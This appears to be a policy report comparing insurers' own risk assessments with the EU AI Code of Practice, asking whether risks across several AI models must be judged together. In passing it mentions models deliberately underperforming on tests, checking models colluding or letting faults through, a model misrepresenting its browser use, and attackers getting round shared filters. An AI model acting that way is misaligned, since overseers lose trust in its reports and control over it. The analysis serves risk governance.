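The NAIC started with trial runs, and in 2012 more than a dozen insurers and groups volunteered sample reports (PropertyCasualty360, 2012). After one of these trials, the NAIC asked insurers for a clearer structure and more detail on their capital and how they reduce risk (Risk.net, *US Orsa pilot reports lack clarity*). PwC (2015) cautioned that volunteers probably had better risk management than other insurers, so the average report may well have been worse.

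In May 2016, little more than a year after the requirement took effect, Elisabetta Russo, the NAIC's adviser on risk management, described the results at a conference. Reviewers had read 70 reports by then. According to Carrier Management (2016), Russo said the reports contained too little about business strategy and future plans, and too few stress tests of all the key risks. The missing stress tests are a serious weakness, because an insurer that tests only some of its risks is unlikely to find out which risks would occur together.

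EIOPA found similar problems in Europe in 2017. According to Hausruckinger and Hanika's summary, insurers made too little use of their ORSA results in their decisions, and some used assessments that did not fit their own business or left out material risks. An ORSA that omits a material risk loses its main advantage over a narrower check. Hausruckinger and Hanika do not say how many insurers EIOPA reviewed.

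Climate change is a more encouraging example. EIOPA published its expectations for climate scenarios in April 2021, but in 2022 it found that only a small minority of insurers used them in their ORSAs. It then issued practical guidance, and a new review in 2024 showed much wider and better use. Hausruckinger and Hanika credit the guidance, which is plausible, but EU lawmakers were also preparing to make climate scenarios compulsory at the time, which gave insurers another reason to start. EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) still lists quality and consistency among the challenges.

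The general duty to assess material risks already covered climate change, but few insurers ran climate scenarios until their supervisor named the risk and explained how to assess it. A general instruction to assess all material risks may therefore achieve little unless someone also specifies the ones insurers tend to neglect.

### Has the ORSA changed what insurers do?

Hausruckinger and Hanika report three surveys, all from the period when the requirement was new:

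| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Casualty Actuarial Society, 2015 | 77% of companies reported little or no change in how they assess whether they have enough capital; 84% reported little or no effect on how they divide capital within the business |
| US insurers, 2015 | 60% believed that the ORSA would improve the management of emerging risks and change how companies are governed |
| 80 Spanish insurers, 2016 | 71.8% saw great value in the ORSA for risk culture and decision-making |

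The surveys' results look contradictory because their questions differed. The American and Spanish insurers gave their opinion of the ORSA, and most liked it. The actuaries' society asked what had changed, which is a better test of the ORSA's effect, and the usual answer was very little. The most common reason companies in that survey gave for doing an ORSA was regulatory compliance. But the low figures do not prove that the exercise was useless, because an insurer that already assessed its capital well would have had little to change.

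A stronger study would follow insurers from before the requirement until some years after it, and compare them with similar insurers that were exempt. In principle, researchers could do this in the US by comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million premium threshold. Hausruckinger and Hanika cite no such study in their discussion of the ORSA.

Such a study would also be difficult. Insurers rarely fail, and GAO found no significant rise in insolvencies even during the financial crisis. ORSA reports are confidential, so if an insurer discovers a dangerous concentration of assets through its ORSA and sells them, outsiders will probably never hear of it.

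### Can an assessment of everything examine anything closely?

An insurer that has to cover every risk in one report may describe each one briefly without testing any of them properly. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had a similar problem when it supervised AIG. It was responsible for the whole company but never understood the unit that did the most damage.

American insurers and regulators still disagree about how much detail an ORSA report needs. NAIC papers from June 2026 include a proposal to stop calling it a "summary", because regulators so often ask for more detail. They also include a complaint that these requests conflict with the principle that the report should match what the insurer tells its managers and board. The proposed compromise is to keep the word "summary" but warn insurers that they may have to supply details. The complaint has some merit, because managers are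 less likely to use a document written mainly for the regulator.

The usual reply to the objection is that the ORSA supplements detailed checks. According to NAIC, US regulators reaffirmed capital formulas as a basic safeguard when they introduced the ORSA. State supervisors still inspect insurers on site, typically every three to five years, and must approve large transactions between an insurer and its sister companies. An insurer can therefore use its ORSA to concentrate on how its risks combine and which parts of the business need a closer look, without re-examining every bond and policy. This division of labour fits what happened at AIG, where a narrow check found the lending problem but nobody considered it together with the swaps.

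The reply works only where the detailed checks exist. Financial Products had no insurance capital requirement, and its supervisor barely examined it until the final weeks. A group ORSA would have had to rely on AIG's own figures for the swaps, and adding those figures to the group's total would not have made them more accurate. Someone independent of such a unit needs to examine its risks in detail before anyone can trust the group's total.

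## What does an AI Model Report cover, and where does the Code look beyond one model?

The Code is strong on the kind of close examination that AIG's credit default swaps didn't get until it was too late. Before a developer puts a model on the EU market, it has to test the model, estimate the harm it could do and justify going ahead. The Code is weaker on adding up risks across models. Several provisions make a developer consider more than one model, but none of them leads to a decision about all its models together.

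### From a list of risks to a decision

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is unusually good at writing and testing software. The Code requires a complete risk assessment of the model before its release.

The developer starts by listing the systemic risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on what it knows about this model, similar models and past incidents. It also considers how each risk could behave, such as whether it could grow with the number of users, spread faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, or allow a few people to do enormous damage.

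Whatever the developer finds, its list includes the four fixed risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

For each risk on the list, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. For the software model, one scenario might be that a criminal group uses it to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write code that exploits the flaw. The Code lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, as long as both are appropriate.

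The developer then analyses each risk. It gathers background information, for instance from incident databases and expert interviews, and tests the model. These tests must be at least state of the art. Testers have to bring out the model's full abilities, using methods as good as those of the people who might misuse it, and guard against a model that deliberately performs badly. In the hospital scenario, a tester who typed a few questions into a chat window would learn little about what a criminal group could achieve with specialised tools and weeks of work. The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks and test methods.

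The developer uses this evidence to estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. The Code lets the developer express the estimate as a single word such as "moderate", a cell in a grid such as "unlikely, high impact", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. It therefore allows, but does not require, a common unit for adding up risks.

The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using the criteria in its Framework. For the four fixed risks, these criteria must include tiers. A tier describes what a model can do, and may also cover how the model tends to behave or how large the estimated risk is. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. For other risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

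A developer might define its top cyber tier as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. A model that completes most of such an attack in tests, but not all of it, falls short of the tier. The developer still has to apply a safety margin, because the tests may have understated the model's abilities, those abilities may improve after the assessment, and attackers may get round the safeguards. A cautious developer would therefore treat the model as if it had reached the tier and add the safeguards the tier requires.

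If the risks are not acceptable, the developer has to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

Tiers based on capability suit a decision about one model, but they don't reflect how many models a developer has released, because a second model with the same abilities falls into the same tier as the first. A tier could account for the number of models or users through the estimated size of the risk, but the Code makes that part of a tier optional.

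Companies that have signed the Code must justify their acceptance criteria, explain how they decided to proceed, and keep records of key decisions for the AI Office. Martino Lena objects that developers choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. This is too strong for companies that have signed the Code, but there is no common standard for these choices. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk, which makes their results hard to compare. Adding up risks across companies would be even harder.

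### What goes into the report

The Model Report presents the assessment to the AI Office. It describes the model, how the developer made it, its versions and its expected uses. It includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. It compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers bring out the model's full abilities, and it explains the limits of each safeguard. It also describes how the developer expects to develop the model over the next six months.

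The central part of the report is a detailed justification for accepting the risks. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. For the software model, the justification might depend on a filter that blocks requests for attack code, and it would fail if attackers found a reliable way around the filter.

These conditions could help a reader spot a common cause of failure. If the justifications in three Model Reports all depend on the same filter, a reader who compares the reports can see that all three would fail if the filter did. But the Code does not require the developer to make that comparison, so the AI Office has to make it.

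A single report should cover many deployments of its model. The Code requires the report to include "the system prompt", the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. A developer may use different prompts for its website, its phone app and the interface it sells to other companies. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) argues that the report must include the prompts for all of the developer's own products.

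One of Chan's reasons is that one prompt alone could mislead the AI Office about the model's safeguards. For example, the chat prompt for xAI's Grok 4 included an instruction to take a non-partisan view on certain political questions, but the prompt for its programming interface did not. The other is that the Code tells developers to consider the software into which a model may be integrated. Chan doubts that the duty extends to prompts written by customers, because a developer cannot foresee them before release. This is one researcher's interpretation, but it fits the Code's text well. Under this interpretation, a report will probably describe the developer's own products better than products that other companies build on the model.

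GovAI found that evaluations of biological risk have mostly focused on the standard public version of a model. The developer's other deployments, such as trusted access programmes for selected users, are evaluated less consistently, although they may materially change the risk.

At a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could supplement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The Code already requires developers to monitor their models after release, including inside their own products. Data on real-world use would improve estimates of one model's risk across its deployments, but a developer would still have to combine the estimates for different models.

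### What counts as one model

How much a Model Report covers depends on what counts as one model. Under the Code's glossary, the versions that "in aggregate" constitute a model's systemic risk include the most advanced ones, copies of these that have few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A developer therefore can't assess only its well-protected chatbot and ignore an unprotected copy kept for research.

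The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training history to define what counts as one model. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives it its general abilities, and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release.

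*EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, explains that a developer's own later work never creates a new model, but another company's work can if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. That company then has duties only for its modification.

| What happens | How many models? |
|---|---|
| A developer turns one pre-trained model into a chatbot and a coding assistant | One |
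| The developer trains the same model further after release | Still one |
| Another company adapts the model with a tenth of the original computing power | Still one |
| Another company adapts it with half of the original computing power | Two, and the other company is responsible for its modification |
| The developer starts a new large pre-training run | Two |

The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so developers have good reason to follow them.

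This broad definition prevents a developer from splitting up a family of products and assessing each one alone. But if one company makes a chatbot, a coding assistant and a research assistant from a single pre-training run, they are versions of one model, and the company has to consider their combined risk. A rival that makes the same three products from three separate runs has three models and no such duty, even though the danger to the public could be identical.

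Models can also be hard to separate, because developers often use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, and sometimes merge several models into one. The Commission acknowledges this difficulty, which is why it interprets the word "model" broadly.

The Code's definition also leaves out a developer's less capable models. The Code normally uses "model" to mean a general-purpose model with systemic risk. For example, a filter that protects three powerful models may be a small AI model. It will appear in those models' assessments as a safeguard, but it won't have its own Model Report.

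### When one report can cover several models

A developer can cover two models in one report if its risk work on one doesn't make sense without reference to the other. Suppose an older model checks everything a new model writes and blocks dangerous answers. The AI Office couldn't judge the new model's safeguards without knowing how well the older one works, so the developer could put both in one report.

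Two models that have only their users in common would probably fail this test. A criminal group might use one to write deceptive emails and the other to attack the network of anyone who replies. Each model's assessment would still make sense on its own, even though the two models are more dangerous together.

The joint report is also optional. A developer can instead write separate reports and refer in each to information it has already given the AI Office. Either approach can show that one model depends on another.

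### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code also connects the assessments of two models by letting a developer skip some of the work if a new model is no more dangerous than an older one. For example, the developer does not need independent outside evaluators for the risk in question, and it may not have to publish a summary of the Model Report.

The older model must qualify as a "safe reference model". Normally this means that it has passed the full assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no other reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can qualify without having passed the full assessment.

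The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer can disregard a small increase if it does not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

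Small increases could add up if each new model served as the reference for the next. The Code probably prevents this, although it doesn't say so directly. A model that has skipped parts of the assessment has not completed the full process, so it should not qualify as a reference.

The Code also deals with one kind of problem that can affect several models at once. If five models rely on the same reference model, and that model turns out to be unsafe, the case for all five weakens. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time if the fault is serious, although the developer must still keep assessing its models in the meantime.

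The comparison establishes whether the new model is worse than the old one but does not measure the risk of having both available. If the new model has the same abilities as the old one but costs a tenth as much to run, many more people could afford to use it for an attack. The test scores would not show this, though a careful developer might recognise that cheap, repeated attacks are a materially different scenario.

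### What "overall systemic risk" means

Measure 4.1 requires a developer to judge each identified risk and "the overall systemic risk", which the Code's glossary does not define. If the phrase meant the risk from everything a developer does, the Code would already contain a close counterpart to the total in a group ORSA.

The AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on the phrase "overall systemic risk", and there seems to be little or no commentary on it. But the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code in detail, the rules on who manages risk inside a company. It uses three standard methods: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. The same methods can help interpret "overall systemic risk".

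In its ordinary sense, "overall" means that the developer has to consider all the risks together, but these could be the risks of one model or of the whole company.

The narrower meaning, a judgement on the combined risks of a single model, has a clear use because the Code tells developers to consider whether one risk can trigger another. Suppose a model falls slightly short of both a developer's cyber tier and its manipulation tier. A criminal group might use it to trick a hospital employee into revealing a password and then to attack the hospital's network. Together, the two risks could be unacceptable even if each was acceptable alone.

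The surrounding text strongly supports this narrower meaning. Measure 4.1 begins with how the developer will decide whether the risks from "the model" are acceptable, and the judgement on overall risk is part of that decision. The identified risks are those the developer listed for that model. In the next step, Measure 4.2, the developer decides whether that model can go ahead. In the commitments on the Framework, security and responsibilities, the drafters wrote "their models" when they meant more than one. In its guidelines, the Commission also expects a developer to assess and mitigate risk "for each model".

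The best argument on the other side is about purpose. The Framework is supposed to ensure that the risks from all of a developer's models are acceptable. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the drafting, tell readers to interpret every commitment in light of its objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. They consider this especially important because AI develops so quickly. A developer would hardly serve that objective by approving ten models separately while knowing that one fault could disable the safeguards on all of them.

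But the narrower reading is more convincing, because it is hard to infer a whole missing procedure from a general purpose. To judge its total risk, a developer would need a list of its models, information about what they share, and a way to combine the results. The steps before Measure 4.1 produce risks, scenarios and estimates for one model. It would be strange for the Code to specify those steps in detail and then introduce a company-wide decision with a single undefined word.

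A reading between these two is also possible. A model's risk depends partly on its surroundings, including the developer's other models. When a developer assesses its fourth model, it could count any extra harm that arises because the other three are already in use. This would catch some dangerous interactions, and it fits the phrase "stemming from the model". But it would still measure only the risk the fourth model adds, so the developer could approve four models in a row without ever judging their combined risk.

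The AI Office could adopt a broader reading in future. The Code requires signatories to interpret it in line with the Office's guidance, and the chairs of the drafting groups have asked the Office to keep supplementing it. For now, a developer that treats "overall systemic risk" as the combined risk of one model has the stronger argument.

### Where the Code reaches beyond one model

The regular assessment of the Framework is the provision closest to an ORSA. At least every 12 months, a developer must examine whether its methods are appropriate for the systemic risks from its models and whether it has followed its Framework.

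A developer has to assess the Framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate. The Code's three examples of such grounds all concern a change in the risks from "at least one" model. Suppose a developer goes from three models to nine, all using the same filter, and each new model passes its own assessment. The developer now depends much more heavily on the filter, but this doesn't clearly match any of the examples.

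The examples are not a complete list, and the yearly assessment would have to account for the nine models. The AI Office could argue that a Framework with no method for handling shared failures is not appropriate for a company whose models all rely on one safeguard. This is probably the best basis in the current text for asking a developer to consider its models together. The assessment would lead to a better method, but the Code doesn't require the developer to use it to judge its total risk.

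When developers assess a model, they also have to consider incidents and near misses involving similar models, including those of other companies. If an attacker defeats the shared filter on one model, the developer has reason to reconsider the other eight and to update their Model Reports if the justifications no longer hold. But this only works after something has gone wrong, whereas an insurer that runs a stress test works out the consequences in advance.

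Other provisions bring the model's surroundings into the assessment. The Code's list of possible risk sources includes the number of users, the model's interactions with other AI systems, its access to those systems as tools, and its tendency to collude or conflict with them. For example, a developer might use one model to write code and another to check it, and the checking model might let through faults that it should report. An assessment of either model ought to consider this, but it would treat the other model as part of the assessed model's surroundings and would not calculate the risk of the pair.

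The Model Report must also describe any use of the model to develop, supervise or evaluate other models. For instance, three reports might show that a developer used the same model to help test all three products. A fault in that model could have caused the tests to miss dangers in each product. These descriptions let the AI Office see some of the links between a developer's models, though a model that the developer never places on the market does not get its own Model Report.

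Under Measure 7.5, the report has to cover material changes to the "systemic risk landscape". The phrase is broad, but the Code's examples are mostly technical discoveries, such as a new way to make models more capable, a more efficient design, a better way to spread training across many sites, and reasoning that people find harder to read. This information helps the AI Office prepare for what other developers may do next. A developer could reasonably mention that its models increasingly depend on one another, but the Code doesn't list this as an example.

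Security suits company-wide rules better, because one break-in could expose several models. The Code requires a developer to define the attackers it wants to withstand, taking into account its models' current and expected abilities, and then to protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. These rules come close to treating the company as a unit, but they cover only theft, leaks and unauthorised access, so they don't cover a filter failure that has another cause.

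Commitment 8 requires a developer to make people inside the company responsible for the risks from all its models. The company must assign four tasks: overseeing how it manages risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. The Framework must describe who does what, according to the European Commission's report on the commitment. For larger companies, the Code suggests an arrangement in which the executive who supports and monitors risk management is not also in charge of research or products.

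A developer that follows this arrangement will have people who can see the risks from every model. They would be the obvious people to estimate the combined risk, and they could do so voluntarily. The Code requires that they have enough staff, money, information and computing power for their work, but it does not require them to make this estimate.

Some Frameworks also include a "marginal-risk" clause, under which a developer may consider making its models more capable because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. The rationale is that if a danger already exists, one more model may add little to it. The AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This caution is justified because if every company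 measures only what it adds to its competitors' risk, each can make a plausible case for going ahead while the total risk keeps growing.

### The missing estimate and decision

A developer following the Code would have much of what it needs to assess its models together: a Framework that takes all its models with systemic risk into account, detailed evidence on each one it sells, information about some of the links between them, and people responsible for the whole. But no provision clearly requires the developer to estimate the combined risk from all its models or to decide whether that total is acceptable.

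The developer with nine models and one filter would have to justify nine separate decisions, but it would not have to work out how much harm could result if all nine models lost the filter on the same day, or decide whether to accept that risk.

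## Can models that are each acceptable add up to an unacceptable risk?

Models that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable risk, because several small risks can sum to a large one, and one shared fault can turn otherwise separate accidents into a single disaster. Which of these a developer should worry about depends on whether its models tend to fail together, and there is very little data on that.

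### Five models and one limit

Take an invented developer with five models on the market. All the figures in this example are made up, and nobody can yet estimate such risks so precisely. Each model has a 0.2% chance per year of causing a severe event, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital network. The developer considers 0.2% acceptable for one model. It also has a limit for the whole company: the chance of a severe event from any of its models must stay below 0.5% a year. (This is the same 1-in-200 level that EU law uses for an insurer's capital.)

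If the models fail independently, the chance of at least one severe event in a year is:

1 − 0.998⁵ ≈ 1.0%

That is twice the developer's limit, although every model passed its own assessment. The developer exceeded the limit when it released its third model, which raised the total to about 0.6%.

Now suppose that all the risk comes from one filter that the five models share. If the filter fails, attackers can misuse all five. The chance of at least one severe event is still only 0.2%, well within the limit, but a year in which the filter failed would bring five severe events at once.

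Many developers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of each model's risk comes from the shared filter and half from its own faults. Then six independent things can go wrong, each with a 0.1% chance, and the chance of at least one severe event is 1 − 0.999⁶, or about 0.6%.

| Source of the risk | Chance of at least one severe event | Chance that all five models fail together | Expected number of affected models per year | Within the 0.5% limit? |
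|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | 1.0% | About 1 in 30 trillion | 0.01 | No |
| Half separate, half shared | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.01 | No |
| Shared filter only | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.01 | Yes |

The expected number of affected models is the same in every row, so a developer that reported only this average would hide the difference. Over 500 years, the developer with separate faults could expect about five separate accidents, while the developer with the shared filter could expect one involving all five models.

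The limit also rejects the separate faults and accepts the shared one, even though the shared one could have a higher expected cost. Five simultaneous attacks could easily do more than five times the damage of one, since hospitals could not send patients to each other and would compete for the same few specialists. If one attack costs €1 billion and five at once cost €10 billion, the expected cost is about €10 million a year with separate faults and €20 million with the shared filter.

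Sharing a safeguard across models can be reasonable, because a developer that puts all its effort into one filter may make it much more reliable than it could make five separate ones. But the developer then needs to know how much depends on that filter.

### Rare failures in heavily used models

A yearly probability also depends on how often people use a model. If a failure occurs once in 10 million uses, a test of 10,000 cases has a 99.9% chance of missing it. At 100 million uses a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day. The developer would need to test about 30 million cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once before release.

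If five models have the same flaw and share those 100 million uses equally, each will fail about twice a day. Even a perfectly accurate assessment of one model would then cover only a fifth of the failures.

Researchers have been trying to forecast rare failures from much smaller tests. A model's answers vary, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measured the probability of a harmful answer to each of many requests. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so they could draw a line through the ten most dangerous requests in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

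They tried this on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of *n* requests produces a harmful answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the same calculation as for the five independent models, with requests in place of models. Jones and colleagues call the result "aggregate risk", but it covers the many uses of one model, not a developer's many models. With 1,000 requests as data, their forecasts of it were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical method.

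The researchers extended their forecasts by at most a factor of a thousand, but going from 10,000 test cases to a single day of 100 million uses is a factor of ten thousand. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, while real attackers change their approach when the first attempt fails, so such forecasts could be too low.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request by altering a model's internal workings so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a case. Their estimates matched those from ordinary repeated testing and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

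They also showed that a single answer can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request sometimes made a harmful answer thousands of times more likely. These models are much weaker than current frontier models, so the percentages do not apply to frontier models, but a developer of any model should be wary of a test that tries each request once.

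In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) instead used real past ChatGPT conversations. They cut each one off after a user message and had a new model write the next answer. They then compared how often the new model misbehaved in this simulation with how often it did after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

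Predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search for something, was 21 times too low. For that model, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It was more useful for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially.

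Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 conversations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is 300 times rarer, and they acknowledge that a catastrophic failure at that rate would probably not appear even in a simulation of a million conversations. Developers can therefore forecast common misbehaviour reasonably well, but they still largely cannot forecast the rare, severe failures that matter most for a company's total risk.

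### Shared evidence and linked models

Models can fail for the same reason even if they share no filter. For example, several may rely on one "safe reference model", or the developer may test them all in the same way and the test may miss the same kind of flaw in each.

Suppose the invented developer's estimate of 0.2% per model is probably right, but there is a 10% chance that its tests missed something and the true figure for every model is 2%. Even if the models fail independently, the chance of at least one severe event rises from 1.0% to about 1.9%. Running the same tests on a sixth model wouldn't reduce this uncertainty.

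Models can also affect each other directly. When one model calls another to do parts of a task, a dangerous job may reach the second model as a series of harmless-looking pieces. A model that writes training material for another may pass on its own faults. Having one model check another's work makes the pair safer only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

For example, a model that writes software might introduce a dangerous flaw in one program out of 1,000, and a second model might miss one flaw in 100 when it checks the code. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous flaw gets through in one program out of 100,000. But suppose the developer trained both models on similar data, and the second model misses half of the flaws that the first tends to introduce. A flaw then gets through in one program out of 2,000, which is 50 times as often. Separate tests of the two models could be accurate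 without revealing this higher rate.

Researchers have also found that people can combine models to do harm that none of them does alone. It may then be unclear which model's assessment should include the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that people usually think about AI risk one system at a time, although harm from several interacting systems may not be traceable to any one of them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) explores such harms through scenarios, including in electricity grids and social welfare. The scenarios help identify possible dangers but do not show how often those dangers would occur.

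A developer could look for these interactions systematically. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends examining a single AI system's features, such as its abilities and specialist knowledge, in pairs to see whether each pair opens a new route to harm, worsens an existing one or changes its nature. The same method would work for pairs of models. Five models make ten pairs and ten models make 45, which is manageable, but the number of larger groups grows much faster. For those, the paper recommends working from known and imagined threats instead of trying every combination.

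### When adding up counts the same harm twice

The main objection to adding up the risks of different models is that the models may share one pool of users and attackers.

Suppose 100 criminal groups want help with a cyberattack, and each of the developer's five models would help 10% of the groups that try it. The developer assesses each model separately and correctly concludes that ten groups could get help from it. Adding the five results gives 50 groups, which is too high.

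If the same tricks work on every model, the same ten groups succeed each time, so the total is ten. If success with one model is unrelated to success with the others, a group that fails with the first model can try the next. The chance that a group gets help from at least one model is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so about 41 groups succeed. The true total is between 10 and 41, depending largely on what the models' safeguards have in common.

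Adding up per-model assessments can also count the same usage more than once. When a developer releases a new model, many people switch to it from an older one. If the developer assumes 100 million requests a day for each of five models, the assessments add up to 500 million, although its customers may make only 100 million in total.

This is a good objection to adding up the figures in separate reports, but not to assessing the models together. To avoid counting the same attackers five times, somebody has to count them once for the whole company and then work out what they could do with all five models. The objection is weaker for loss of control, because a model that acts against its developer's wishes doesn't need an attacker, so five such models may well be five separate sources of danger.

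### Why the insurers' formula does not carry over

The square-root formula behind the SCR, which combines an insurer's risks into one amount of capital, doesn't work well for combining the risks of several AI models. This is mainly because AI risks lack a common unit of loss and reliable correlations, and there is no capital that could absorb the worst harms.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review by researchers from more than a dozen organisations, notes that harms as different as deaths, financial losses and violations of rights may have no common measure. California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition gives developers no way to add 20 deaths to $600 million in damage.

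The correlations are even harder to estimate. Insurers struggle to do it with decades of data. AI developers have no record of catastrophic failures to estimate them from, and they replace their models so often that any record would soon be out of date.

Capital lets an insurer pay what it owes after a year of heavy losses. An AI developer with enough capital could compensate a hospital for a cyberattack, but it could not make up for the deaths in an engineered pandemic.

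A deeper difference is that the formula's diversification benefit doesn't apply to public harm. For five equal, uncorrelated risks, the formula gives √5, or about 2.2, times one risk instead of five times. This makes sense for an insurer because a good year in one line of business helps pay for a bad year in another. But people harmed by a developer's coding model are no better off if its chatbot causes little harm that year. The expected harm to the public is the full sum across the models, once the developer has removed any double counting.

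The 1-in-200 level is also a poor guide to how much risk of mass deaths the public should accept, because it was designed for an insurer's finances. Ziosi and colleagues report that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable in the UK nuclear industry. The hypothetical developer's limit of 0.5% is 50 times as high, though the comparison is rough because the events differ.

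*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five industries combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against events they treat as unacceptable. Such guarantees are difficult to give for AI because developers train their models instead of designing them part by part, and so cannot fully explain how they work.

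### What AI risk modelling offers instead

Researchers have begun to model how an AI system could lead to a particular harm, instead of combining finished risk scores. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) choose a scenario and estimate four quantities: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. They estimate these first without AI assistance and then with it. To estimate the difference, they ask experts what attackers could do with a model that can solve a particular test problem.

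For example, 100 criminal groups might each attempt ten attacks a year, with a 1% chance of success and €1 million of damage each time. The expected damage is €10 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups to 120, the attempts to 15 and the chance of success to 1.5%, the expected damage rises to €27 million. None of the three changes is dramatic, but together they almost triple the harm. (These figures are invented too.)

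The approach can also represent common causes. Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows to each event from the things that influence it. If an attacker's skill affects several steps of an attack, the skill appears once, with an arrow to each step. A developer could represent a shared filter the same way, with arrows to all the models that rely on it. Because the calculation starts with attackers instead of models, it could also avoid counting the same criminal group five times. But the method deals with attack scenarios, and a developer would have to extend it to cover all its models.

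A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and measured harm as economic damage per year. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. Nine cybersecurity experts provided estimates for one scenario. For the rest, the researchers used language models to play the experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. Where both made estimates, the language models tended to predict less total risk than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, which is sensible because the numbers depend heavily on judgement.

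*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes using expected harm to set minimum standards for all companies. Its method is to estimate the extra harm from AI for each type of attack, add up the estimates, and adjust the total for how the developer releases the model. Limiting access to a few trusted users reduces the total, and publishing the model for anyone to download can increase it.

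Their inputs are also uncertain. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, within a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their other figures for cyber risk are illustrative. They found the evidence on biological risk too thin to propose a number. So even a developer that could add up all its cyber risks in dollars would have no comparable figure to add for biological risk.

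Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, calls this assumption "rarely justified". For instance, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. If two steps of an attack each have a 10% chance of success and are unrelated, both succeed 1% of the time. If the same ability determines both, both succeed 10% of the time.

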